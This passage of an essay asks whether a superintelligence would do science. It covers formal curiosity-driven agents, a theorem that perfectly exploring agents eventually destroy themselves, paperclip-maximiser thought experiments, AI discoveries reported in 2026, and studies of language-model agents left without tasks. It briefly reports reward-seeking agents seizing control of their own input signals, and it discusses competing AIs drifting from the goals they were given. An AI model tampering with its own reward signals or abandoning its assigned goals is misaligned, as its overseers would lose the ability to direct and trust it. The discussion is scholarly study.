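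A related worry is that a curious agent could tamper with its own senses. Orseau discusses this in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He and Mark Ring had found that some reward-seeking agents would take control of their own input signals, like laboratory rats that press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. He argues that a knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't do this, because knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked. An agent that wrote its own observations would already know what they would be. This is convincing for an information seeker, but an entropy seeker in a random world could meet its goal by connecting its sensors to a random number generator.

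### How much there is to learn

An agent can't lose more uncertainty than it starts with. The information it expects to gain over its whole existence is at most the entropy of its prior (the weights it gives its hypotheses before it observes anything). If it starts with a million equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most just under 20 bits, however long it lives and whatever resources it has for experiments.

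Orseau and colleagues were mainly interested in a much larger set, every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. They based the prior on Ray Solomonoff's, which favours simple hypotheses. In the standard version, a hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. These weights shrink so slowly as programs get longer that the prior's entropy is infinite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* warns that the value of a plan may then not converge to a finite number when the agent looks infinitely far ahead. It proposes either making the agent care less about the distant future or using a prior with finite entropy, and both remedies work for the information seeker. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses the second, giving each hypothesis a weight proportional to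 2 to the power −K(1 + ε), where ε can be any positive number. The designer's choice of weights thus determines whether a knowledge seeker can expect to gain a finite or an infinite amount of information.

Even with infinite entropy, the agent can learn only a limited amount in any particular world. Its forecast is a weighted average over hypotheses that include the true one. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the agent gives any observations at least w times their true probability. It can therefore expect at most log₂(1/w) more bits of surprise in total than an observer who knew the truth from the start. If a program of a billion bits describes our universe, the limit is roughly a billion bits. After that, the agent could keep experimenting, since it has no other goal, but it would learn less and less.

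The limits above cover what an agent can learn by observing the world and leave out most of what theorists do, so they don't conflict with Dyson's suggestion that mathematics makes inquiry endless. These ideal agents know every consequence of every hypothesis they hold, so they would learn nothing from proving a theorem or calculating how a protein folds from physical laws they already knew. Humans have known the basic equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century and still struggle to work out what they imply. A real superintelligence would presumably have the same problem, because its computing power would be finite.

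The choice of hypotheses also determines what counts as knowledge. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies software for experimenting with such agents, describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", but that choice can change the quantity greatly. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times and seals each result in an envelope. An agent given a separate, equally likely hypothesis for every possible sequence of results gains 1,000 bits by opening all the envelopes, while an agent whose only hypothesis is that the results are random gains none. If the first agent's only hypotheses about whether there is life on Europa are "yes" and "no", learning the answer is worth at most 1 bit to it. It would therefore value opening the envelopes at least 1,000 times as highly, and the formula provides no basis for calling this a mistake.

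No computer could run either agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer can approximate a nearly optimal information-seeking policy. A program could keep revising its answer and would eventually settle on a good one, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

### Curiosity in the service of reward

Most designers want an agent that does something useful as well as learning, so they add curiosity to an agent that seeks reward. They usually start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an ideal agent that expects the world to follow some computer program and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Much like the machines in the previous section, AIXI explores when it expects that to increase its reward. It may therefore stop exploring too early and never correct a mistake in its prior.

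One demanding standard for a better explorer is strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that any agent could achieve from its current position. The weak version requires this only on average over time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), which introduced both standards, showed that agents that never act at random cannot meet the strong one under any reasonable way of discounting future rewards. The proof does not cover agents that sometimes act at random, such as one that explores with probability 1/t at step t. Such an agent explores less and less often but never stops for good.

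Cohen and colleagues used this opening in 2019 to build Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At each step Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, including those it could have begun a few steps earlier. For an expedition of m steps, the probability that it takes the next action is the smaller of two numbers:

1 / (m²(m + 1))  and  η × expected information gain

Here η is a constant that sets how strongly Inq responds to a chance to learn. The first number stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rare. The second makes Inq explore more when there is more to find out. When it is not exploring, Inq takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. Its prior has finite entropy, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of exploring falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq meets the strong standard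 as long as it does not become ever more far-sighted with age.

### Curiosity killed the cat

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its environment meets one condition, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

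Here, an event is "accessible" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, without end, in which the agent could follow a definite plan for a fixed number of steps and have more than some fixed chance of causing the event. It becomes "inaccessible" if no such situation keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction is inaccessible to it. For example, an autopilot that could not possibly crash its aircraft would no longer have much control over it.

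The condition, called the No Heaven Assumption, is that the reward the agent can expect never converges to the maximum possible. If it did, the agent would be in a "heaven" and could safely stop looking for anything better.

For the proof, suppose the agent has jumped off a particular ledge 20 times, has survived each time with some damage, and never jumps again. There is a possible world that matches the real one until the twenty-first jump, which leads to maximum reward for ever. A computer program could simulate that world, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too. But the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it would pass up maximum reward at every later opportunity to jump, which would break the guarantee.

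The same argument applies after any number of jumps and to any plan that a computer could carry out, so the agent must try every such plan infinitely often. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 jumps is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving an unlimited number is zero. The same calculation applies to events that don't involve the agent, such as the flooding of a city.

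A destroyed agent still meets the standard because the standard compares it with the best that any agent could do from its current position, and none could do better from there. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem is slightly milder, in that the event happens or stops being accessible on a regular basis. Cohen and colleagues add that the results hold for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq, even without the No Heaven Assumption.

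One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and could never settle the question. He later saw this as the moment he realised that he did not want to be asymptotically optimal.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem sets no deadline, so an agent could survive for a trillion years before running its fatal experiment. The theorem also assumes that the agent can act forever, which may not be physically possible.

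The guarantee is extreme because the agent must eventually do well in every computable world, including worlds designed purely to punish caution. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can meet even the weak standard, so no real machine could, however intelligent. A real system could still explore much more than is safe and run some of the same risk, but the theorem does not quantify that risk.

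A superintelligence that weighed the value of information would behave more like AIXI, which can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two possible actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has an even chance of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. Early on, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.5875 per step, with later steps counting for less. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to about 1%. Another try would then lower the expected reward to at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again, and if it is wrong about the action, it never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring until they are sure.

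Their main criticism is of their own field, where researchers often assume that an agent can return to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. This is true of a video game that restarts, but not of a chemistry laboratory or a planet. An exploration method that works well under this assumption might fail catastrophically without it. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

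The theorem doesn't apply to a pure knowledge seeker, because such an agent doesn't try to maximise reward. Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape. An agent in a trap has little left to observe, so a curious agent has a reason to stay alive for as long as it expects to learn more by doing so. But it can avoid only the dangers it already suspects, and pursuing knowledge keeps taking it to the places it knows least about.

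## Which unsolved questions in physics, chemistry and biology would be pursued

People who expect a superintelligence to do science usually have particular questions in mind, such as what dark matter is or how life began. Whether it would work on them depends on its goals, and two superintelligences with different goals could both do a great deal of research on very different questions. Six questions that were still open in late 2026 illustrate this.

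### Six open questions

Astronomers can tell from the motions of stars and galaxies that about five-sixths of the matter in the universe is dark matter, but they have detected it only through its gravity and don't know what it is. Physicists have no tested theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how gravity works where quantum effects are strong. They also don't know whether protons eventually decay, or whether empty space is stable. Chemists can't reliably design superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance, or catalysts, which speed up chemical reactions. Biologists don't know how life began, or exactly how a genome produces an organism that matures and ages.

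This section compares two superintelligences with limited resources. One wants only paperclips, so it values an answer only if that answer might change what it does. The other is an information seeker, as defined by Orseau and colleagues, and prefers the experiment expected to yield the most bits of information per unit of resources. Nobody has calculated these values, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

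| Question | Value to the paperclip maker | Value to the information seeker, per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | Low at first, perhaps high once its plans span galaxies | Moderate: very different hypotheses, but expensive detectors |
| Quantum gravity | Low: existing theories cover almost anything it could build | Low: much to learn, but decisive experiments are out of reach |
| Stability of matter and the vacuum | Possibly high if it wants paperclips to last | Low: few possible answers and long waits |
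| Superconductors and catalysts | High: less waste and faster production | None for an ideal agent, high for a real one |
| Origin of life | Very low | Fairly high: many rival hypotheses and small laboratory tests |
| Genomes and ageing | Very low, unless it depends on living things | High: a vast amount to learn from cheap samples |

The two machines agree about quantum gravity because a direct test might need particle energies about a thousand trillion times those of today's largest collider. They nearly agree about dark matter, though for different reasons. There is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, so a machine that found a way to use it might multiply its resources. That is probably impossible, but even a small chance of success can justify the research if the machine's plans are large enough.

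The paperclip maker has more reason than the information seeker to study whether matter is stable. If matter lasts forever, the paperclip maker can build slowly and waste nothing, but if protons decay, its time is limited. It has no such reason to study a collapse of empty space that it could neither cause nor prevent. The information seeker would need a very large experiment to gain at most 1 bit from learning whether protons decay, and a few more from learning how long they last. Experiments suggest an average lifetime of more than 10³⁴ years for the type of decay that physicists have searched for most thoroughly. A million tonnes of water contains about 3.3 × 10³⁵ protons, so if the average were 10³⁵ years, about three of them would decay each year.

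The answer in the row on superconductors and catalysts depends on how much computing the information seeker can do. Physicists already know the laws that govern electrons and atomic nuclei, so an ideal agent would learn nothing by testing a material. A real machine would learn something from nearly every test. Choosing five metals from a list of 40 and mixing them in steps of 5% gives about 2.5 billion possible alloys. The paperclip maker would stop once it found a catalyst so good that looking for a better one wasn't worthwhile. The information seeker would be as willing to test useless alloys as useful ones, provided that it couldn't predict the results.

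The differences are largest in biology, where humans would probably put ageing first. The paperclip maker can use today's chemistry without knowing how chemistry produced the first cell, so the origin of life matters to it mainly as a clue to whether it has rivals elsewhere. The information seeker has many hypotheses to choose between, such as whether self-copying molecules or metabolism came first, and whether this happened in pools on land or at vents on the sea floor. It can test some of them in the laboratory, although four billion years of geology have destroyed much of the direct evidence. A single human genome would also give it up to six billion bits, because the genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, and learning what the letters do would add more.

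### Trivial truths

The useless alloys, like the sealed coin flips, show that an information seeker can gain many bits from trivial facts. Counting the grains of sand on a beach could give it far more bits than learning what dark matter is. Counting sand takes a lot of work, but an agent that considers every number of dust specks on a desk from 0 to 63 equally likely can gain 6 bits in a minute or two by counting them. Telling a machine to seek knowledge is therefore not enough to make it do science.

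Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, thinks it would be ridiculous to say that someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed an opportunity for intellectual enrichment. He is arguing against the philosophers Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, who hold that every truth is worth having to some degree, though other things often matter more. Grimm imagines a reader in a library who turns over a sheet of paper lying face down because she is curious about it. If any truth would satisfy her, why does she look at the paper instead of counting the 53 specks of dust on the desk? She could also produce new truths all day by joining her existing beliefs in pairs.

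Kvanvig and Lynch could reply that she ignores the dust only because life is short. Grimm answers that counting the dust would seem no more worthwhile to someone immortal. This matters for a superintelligence, which might have time for both the paper and the dust. But Grimm relies on our intuition, which a machine might not share.

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2014), the philosopher Nick Treanor replies that arguments of this kind confuse the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of the truth it expresses. If one short sentence can express much more truth than another, someone who wanted as much truth as possible might still study the tides rather than the phone book. This could support the idea that inquiry aims at truth, but a designer would still need a way to measure the amount of truth, and measuring it in bits would favour counting grains of sand. Schmidhuber's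 compression progress is a better measure, because knowing the number of grains on one beach does little to shorten a record of anything else.

Grimm himself suggests that intellectual curiosity responds to one kind of question, which is why things are one way rather than another. For example, people see the moon as a sliver one week and full soon afterwards, and want to know what makes the difference. Such questions are endless, so curiosity can be inexhaustible without extending to everything. Grimm compares this to infinite sets of different sizes (though he gets the example backwards, saying that there are more natural numbers than real numbers).

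He separates this from curiosity that comes from practical concerns. Academic philosophers eagerly follow news of who is moving to which department, but they would soon lose interest in the same gossip from Alpha Centauri. Some of our interest in ageing may also come from practical concerns, so a machine that never aged might not share it.

The suggestion explains a lot about people, but I doubt a designer could use it as it stands, because a question can have the right form and still be dull. One example is why there are 53 specks of dust on the desk rather than 54.

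### Whether interest has to be human

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that more intelligence would not settle which scientific questions are worth pursuing. Many systems that follow simple rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. In his Rule 30, each cell in a row is black or white depending on three cells in the row above, and nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the middle column. Science works where shortcuts exist, and there are always more of them to find. Computation alone doesn't determine which ones are worth finding, and Wolfram concludes that the choice depends on what people care about.

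The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. If computation doesn't settle which questions matter, something else has to, but it need not be a human interest. A superintelligence that wanted to make paperclips would also pursue some questions and ignore the rest. Wolfram could reply that we wouldn't recognise the result as science, and he might be right about much of it.

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Mario Krenn, who uses AI to design physics experiments, and the philosopher Heather Champion hope to define interest without reference to humans. They want measures of curiosity, surprise, interest and novelty that a computer could calculate and that would apply equally to people and machines. One existing measure, Bayesian surprise, is how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. Orseau's agent maximises the expected value of this measure, called information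 gain, so using the measure alone would also favour counting sand.

A standard account from psychology holds that people find something interesting if it is new and complex but they also feel able to understand it. This would exclude the phone book, which is easy to understand but hardly complex in the relevant sense. Interest would also depend on ability, so a superintelligence might find our open problems too easy to be interesting and prefer ones that we couldn't understand.

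Krenn and Champion admit they are a long way from a working definition. In the SciMuse project, more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, and Krenn's team still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. They also describe Chef Watson, an IBM system that looked for recipes that were both surprising and pleasant. It measured surprise with a formula but estimated pleasantness from data on what people like to eat. Both projects relied on human taste to judge qualities that nobody knew how to define. This supports Wolfram for now, though someone could still find a better measure.

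### What AI had helped to discover by late 2026

People also chose the topic that led to a disputed 2026 discovery. Biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern somewhat resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes.

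Nobody has shown what the newly described system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. It claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group found that pattern more than a year earlier. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the group had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' transcripts, and no public evidence shows that it used his work. The finding is a promising lead, but its novelty and importance are unsettled.

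Other results are modest but somewhat better supported. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a Google system, Co-Scientist, that proposed how certain pieces of DNA move between bacteria. A separate human-led project confirmed the mechanism. Another system, Robin, suggested two drugs for a common cause of blindness, and both gave encouraging results in laboratory tests outside the body. A robotic chemist called ChemAgents ran 100 automated experiments to find a good five-metal catalyst. In physics, GPT-5.2 Pro helped find a general formula for interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, and researchers verified it. Krenn's programs have produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than human designs. His team can calculate that the designs work, but after half a year of analysis it still didn't understand why.

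None of these results answers any of the six questions, though the catalyst work bears directly on one of them.

AI has achieved much more in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Volunteers had compiled the code dozens of times, used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the right statement, and run several separate proof checkers.

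The confirmation is about as strong as it can be for a proof that nobody fully understands. Alpöge himself says he has not mastered all the mathematics in it. To award its $1 million prize for a solution, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, are the subject of another Clay prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal system had proved that smooth flows can break down in finite time, and the company released a written proof and a Lean version. The announcement led to a dispute over credit. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof for a fluid with no outside force, the case that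 many mathematicians regard as the real problem, according to Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026). Their proof depends on a numerical calculation that they had not released when they announced the result.

OpenAI's largest release is harder to judge. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it has revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*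 (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. People have to check the rest, and most of that checking has not been done.

A Lean check also can't establish who had an idea first. In August, OpenAI released ten results on problems on which it said there had been no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

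People chose nearly all of these problems. A partial exception is a result about the Riemann zeta function that Anthropic published in August. Staff had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved this other result along the way and offered to write it up. This shows that a research agent can arrive at a question nobody gave it while working on an assigned task.

### Why mathematics moves faster

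AI systems have made the most progress in mathematics largely because a computer can check the answers. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that the proof checker Lean can reject thousands of a model's flawed arguments without taking up a mathematician's time. The model can then try again immediately. It needs only computers, and a thousand copies can work on a thousand problems.

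A biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Robin's developers estimate that Robin took half an hour to analyse papers that would have taken people 294 hours. If the same project also needed 2,000 hours in the laboratory, that saving would shorten it by only about 13%. Research on ageing is slower still, since a mouse lives for two or three years and a person for about 80. Scientists can run many experiments at once, but that doesn't make the animals age faster.

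A superintelligence could avoid some of this waiting by simulating what known laws imply. Better simulations should help most with superconductors and catalysts, and to some extent with genomes, where the physics is familiar but the calculations are too large for us. They would help much less with dark matter or quantum gravity, because nobody knows which laws to simulate. If protons decay, a superintelligence might design a better detector, but it would still have to wait for a proton to decay, and it could shorten the wait only by watching more protons, which takes more matter.

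## Whether training gives AI systems a taste for inquiry

People chose nearly all the problems that AI systems had solved by late 2026, so those results are weak evidence of what the systems would choose to study on their own. Their choices would depend largely on how training had shaped them.

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind Claude and GPT, to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. They then give it tasks, such as fixing faulty software, and a training program slightly strengthens whatever in the model led to a good score. The program responds only to what the model does, not why. Suppose a model fixes more bugs when it reads the whole project before changing anything. Training will make it read more. The model might do this because it expects reading to help, or it might come to read whether or not it expects that. As long as reading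 does help, both versions get the same scores, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

### How a useful habit could become a goal

A model that reads even when reading won't help with its task would have a taste for inquiry. Humans are a precedent, since they value even knowledge they'll never use. Similarly, a liking for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and people now drink diet cola even though they know it won't nourish them.

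The precedent may not carry over to machines. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls human evolution a bad analogy for AI training. Each generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps in total, but what they learn is lost when they die. Differences in breeding success then slightly change the mix of traits in the next generation. Pope is writing about abilities, but his point may matter for goals too. Evolution couldn't pass on what an animal had learned, and an inborn urge to learn was one of the few things it could pass on. AI training keeps what the model has learned, so the urge is less necessary.

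A model might also pick up curiosity by imitation. Human writing is full of curious people, and a model that predicts their words well can imitate them, but it can imitate bored people too. Developers then train the model to play a fairly consistent character, and if that character is inquisitive, the model will tend to act inquisitively, though not necessarily in the way a person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models left to direct their own learning choose different goals than people do.

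### Selection for intelligence itself

A stronger argument, associated with the philosopher Nick Land, relies on competition between AI systems rather than on the details of their training. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that reasoning alone cannot make a mind adopt a particular goal. But it claims that when self-improving agents compete, selection favours those whose goals include becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding more of the world. On this view, if such agents all tend towards one final goal, it will be intelligence itself rather than human morality or making paperclips.

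*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that an AI that didn't have to make useless paperclips would become better at surviving than the AIs that did, and would eventually displace them. On this argument, a goal given to an AI is unstable. It may last a long time, but once lost it will not return.

A small handicap can be fatal in a long competition. Suppose one machine reinvests everything it gains and grows by 10% a year, while another uses 1% of its gains to make paperclips and grows by 9.9%. If they start out the same size, the first will be ten times as large as the second after about 2,500 years, which is a short time for a machine that plans on the scale of galaxies.

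But a paperclip maker that understood this would stop making paperclips until it had won the competition. Until then it would reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, just like a machine that wanted intelligence for its own sake, so selection could not favour one over the other. Defenders of Land's view answer that under such competition the distinction between means and ends breaks down. They are partly right, since a machine that put off its paperclips for ever would never behave like a paperclip maker. But the competition might end, and a superintelligence with no serious rivals could start making paperclips at once. The goal is also unstable only if small changes in it build up as the machine copies or improves itself. Computers can copy a file exactly and check the result, so a machine that wanted to keep its goal would be much more likely to succeed than a species is to keep a trait.

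Another problem with using the selection argument to show that a superintelligence would do science for ever is that pursuing useless knowledge is as much of a handicap as making useless paperclips. A machine that devoted a hundredth of its gains to studying microbes under the ice of Europa, with no prospect of using the results, would fall behind as fast as the paperclip maker. If Land is right, the winners will want whatever knowledge makes them more capable. They might study a great deal of physics and computer science, and some subjects that only looked useless, but selection would work against any fondness for questions whose answers never became useful.

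### Telling a taste from its substitutes

Several things besides a taste for exploring could lead an agent to explore without a task. These causes differ in what would make the agent stop.

| Why the agent explores | What should make it stop |
|---|---|
| It has a taste for finding things out | Having nothing left to find out |
| It expects the answers to be useful | Learning that it will never use them |
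| Its instructions describe it as curious | Removing or reversing the description |
| Something keeps prompting it to act | Ending the prompts |

Some agents keep going simply because they have already started, so activity without a task is weak evidence of curiosity. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers interrupted agents partway through simulated household jobs, science exercises and shopping trips, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see what they had done and which actions were available, and they sometimes still chose another action.

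A taste for inquiry is hardest to distinguish from an expectation that the answers will be useful, because almost anything might turn out to be useful one day. The best time to test for the difference would be just before the agent's memory is erased. If the agent knew that nothing it learned could help it or anyone else, and it still gave up something it valued to look inside a sealed box, expected usefulness would be a poor explanation for its choice.

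Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose a related test. Among actions that are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers switch off the internal signal that rewards learning. They argue that today's language-model agents explore by chance rather than from curiosity. Once training is over, a language model is a fixed rule that turns its input text into probabilities for the next word. Drawing more randomly from those probabilities makes the agent's actions more varied but doesn't make the agent better at predicting its surroundings.

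By their definition, a curious agent has to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly by how much it expects to learn from them, and keep the improvement after the observations are gone. To be curious in an open-ended way, it also has to choose its own questions. For example, suppose two agents are studying a new material. The first thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in any order. Only the second is curious in this sense, because it works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment for which those predictions differ most, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

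The definition describes what an information seeker does, and it comes from the tradition that Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors, helped to found. It is a good standard for when to use the word "curious", but it can't settle whether a superintelligence would do science unprompted, because a machine could do a lot of science without meeting the definition. If nobody can inspect a system's workings and it hasn't passed the tests, Amayuelas and colleagues say that its curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that it has none.

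### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six language models no task and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its output at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The models could save notes and message a human operator, who mostly just answered.

The agents set themselves projects in seven of the 18 runs, devised experiments on their own thinking in four, and philosophised about their own nature in the other seven.

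| Model | Built projects | Studied its own thinking | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent came fairly close to ordinary research. It recalled how ants find routes by laying scent trails and thought of adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes. It turned this idea into an algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code and found four bugs. A Gemini agent tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle. It expected to message the operator but read its notes instead, and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result".

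This apparent curiosity followed instructions in the prompt, which described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose for itself what to explore. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said much the same thing. The software also started a new cycle whenever an agent finished one, so no agent could stop. The agents had nothing to examine except their own notes and what they remembered from training, so it is not surprising that so many examined themselves.

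The prompt doesn't explain the differences between the models, though. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, and all three Opus runs produced philosophy. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the text and methods used in training. He ran each model only three times, however, and with little randomness in its word choice, which tends to make repeated runs alike. Grok 4 still did something different each time, even on the least random setting. The study is some evidence that training gives models different habits for filling free time, but much weaker evidence that inquiry is the usual habit.

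### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated island they could investigate, with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent was a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, controlling a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The agent saw the island only as text. Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours there with no assigned task. Every hour the software reset the island and the agent's working memory but kept its written notes.

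The agents climbed, stacked cubes into towers, laid out pictures on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also did experiments. One noticed that a block thrown during a jump went unusually high, and guessed that the block kept the agent's own upward speed. If so, a block thrown while falling should not go as high as one thrown from the ground. The agent tested this and found it was true. Six of the agents discovered that they could throw blocks higher by jumping first, which the researchers hadn't known was possible. Another AI had added the rule while writing the simulator's code.

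Other agents were worse scientists. One recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and never stepped onto a raised platform. It spent most of its thirty hours making pictures out of cubes. Even the agent that tested its throws spent the second half of its run mainly laying out patterns. It made a different one each hour, but they can't have taught it much about the island. Cloos and colleagues call the behaviour play, which describes these later hours better than curiosity does.

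All thirteen agents had a file that included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and described them as loving to explore and learn new things. To test its effect, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a habit of exploring can come from training rather than from a description in the prompt.

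The evidence is still not very strong. The comparison counted which activities from a fixed list appeared in the agents' notes, not how much the agents experimented. The five agents also still had a note template with prompts for hypotheses and for what would confirm or refute each one. Whenever they finished, they still received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

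That message matters because the model often tried to finish. Without the hourly resets, the agents also became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Five of the thirteen never reached the island's highest point, so they didn't stop because they had learned everything about a small island. The idling might be a weakness of current models in very long sessions and not a lack of interest, but nobody has yet seen these agents explore for thirty hours without being prodded.

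The researchers also gave the curious file to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported making a picture on the ground, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. So the description isn't enough to produce the behaviour. The model seems to matter more, although each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, which may explain some of the difference.

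Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones played more. In their first ten hours, the Opus agents scored about five times as high for play as agents running the much smaller Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. The judge that gave the scores was itself a Claude model, which weakens the case for extending this trend to a superintelligence. Greater ability also doesn't seem to bring more exploration by itself, since GPT-5.5 is a capable system that did little.

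The exploring helped the agents with some later tasks. The researchers gave the thirteen experienced agents four set one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen newcomers. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building one tall tower. The model itself hadn't changed, so the experienced agents' only advantage was their notes. One agent's notes mentioned jumping before throwing. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, the time the agent needed to land a block on the highest point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Another agent got better at building towers after the researchers deleted a false belief from its notes.

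These results support the first half of the argument about habits, that exploring without a purpose can improve later performance. If developers trained models on free exploration followed by tasks, this might well strengthen whatever led the models to explore. That might be a taste for inquiry, but a model that explored because it expected a test later would do just as well.

### Agents that read and do nothing

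Many AI agents do very little when they are free to choose what to do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing up a budget. The files contained problems that an agent could find and fix. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task."

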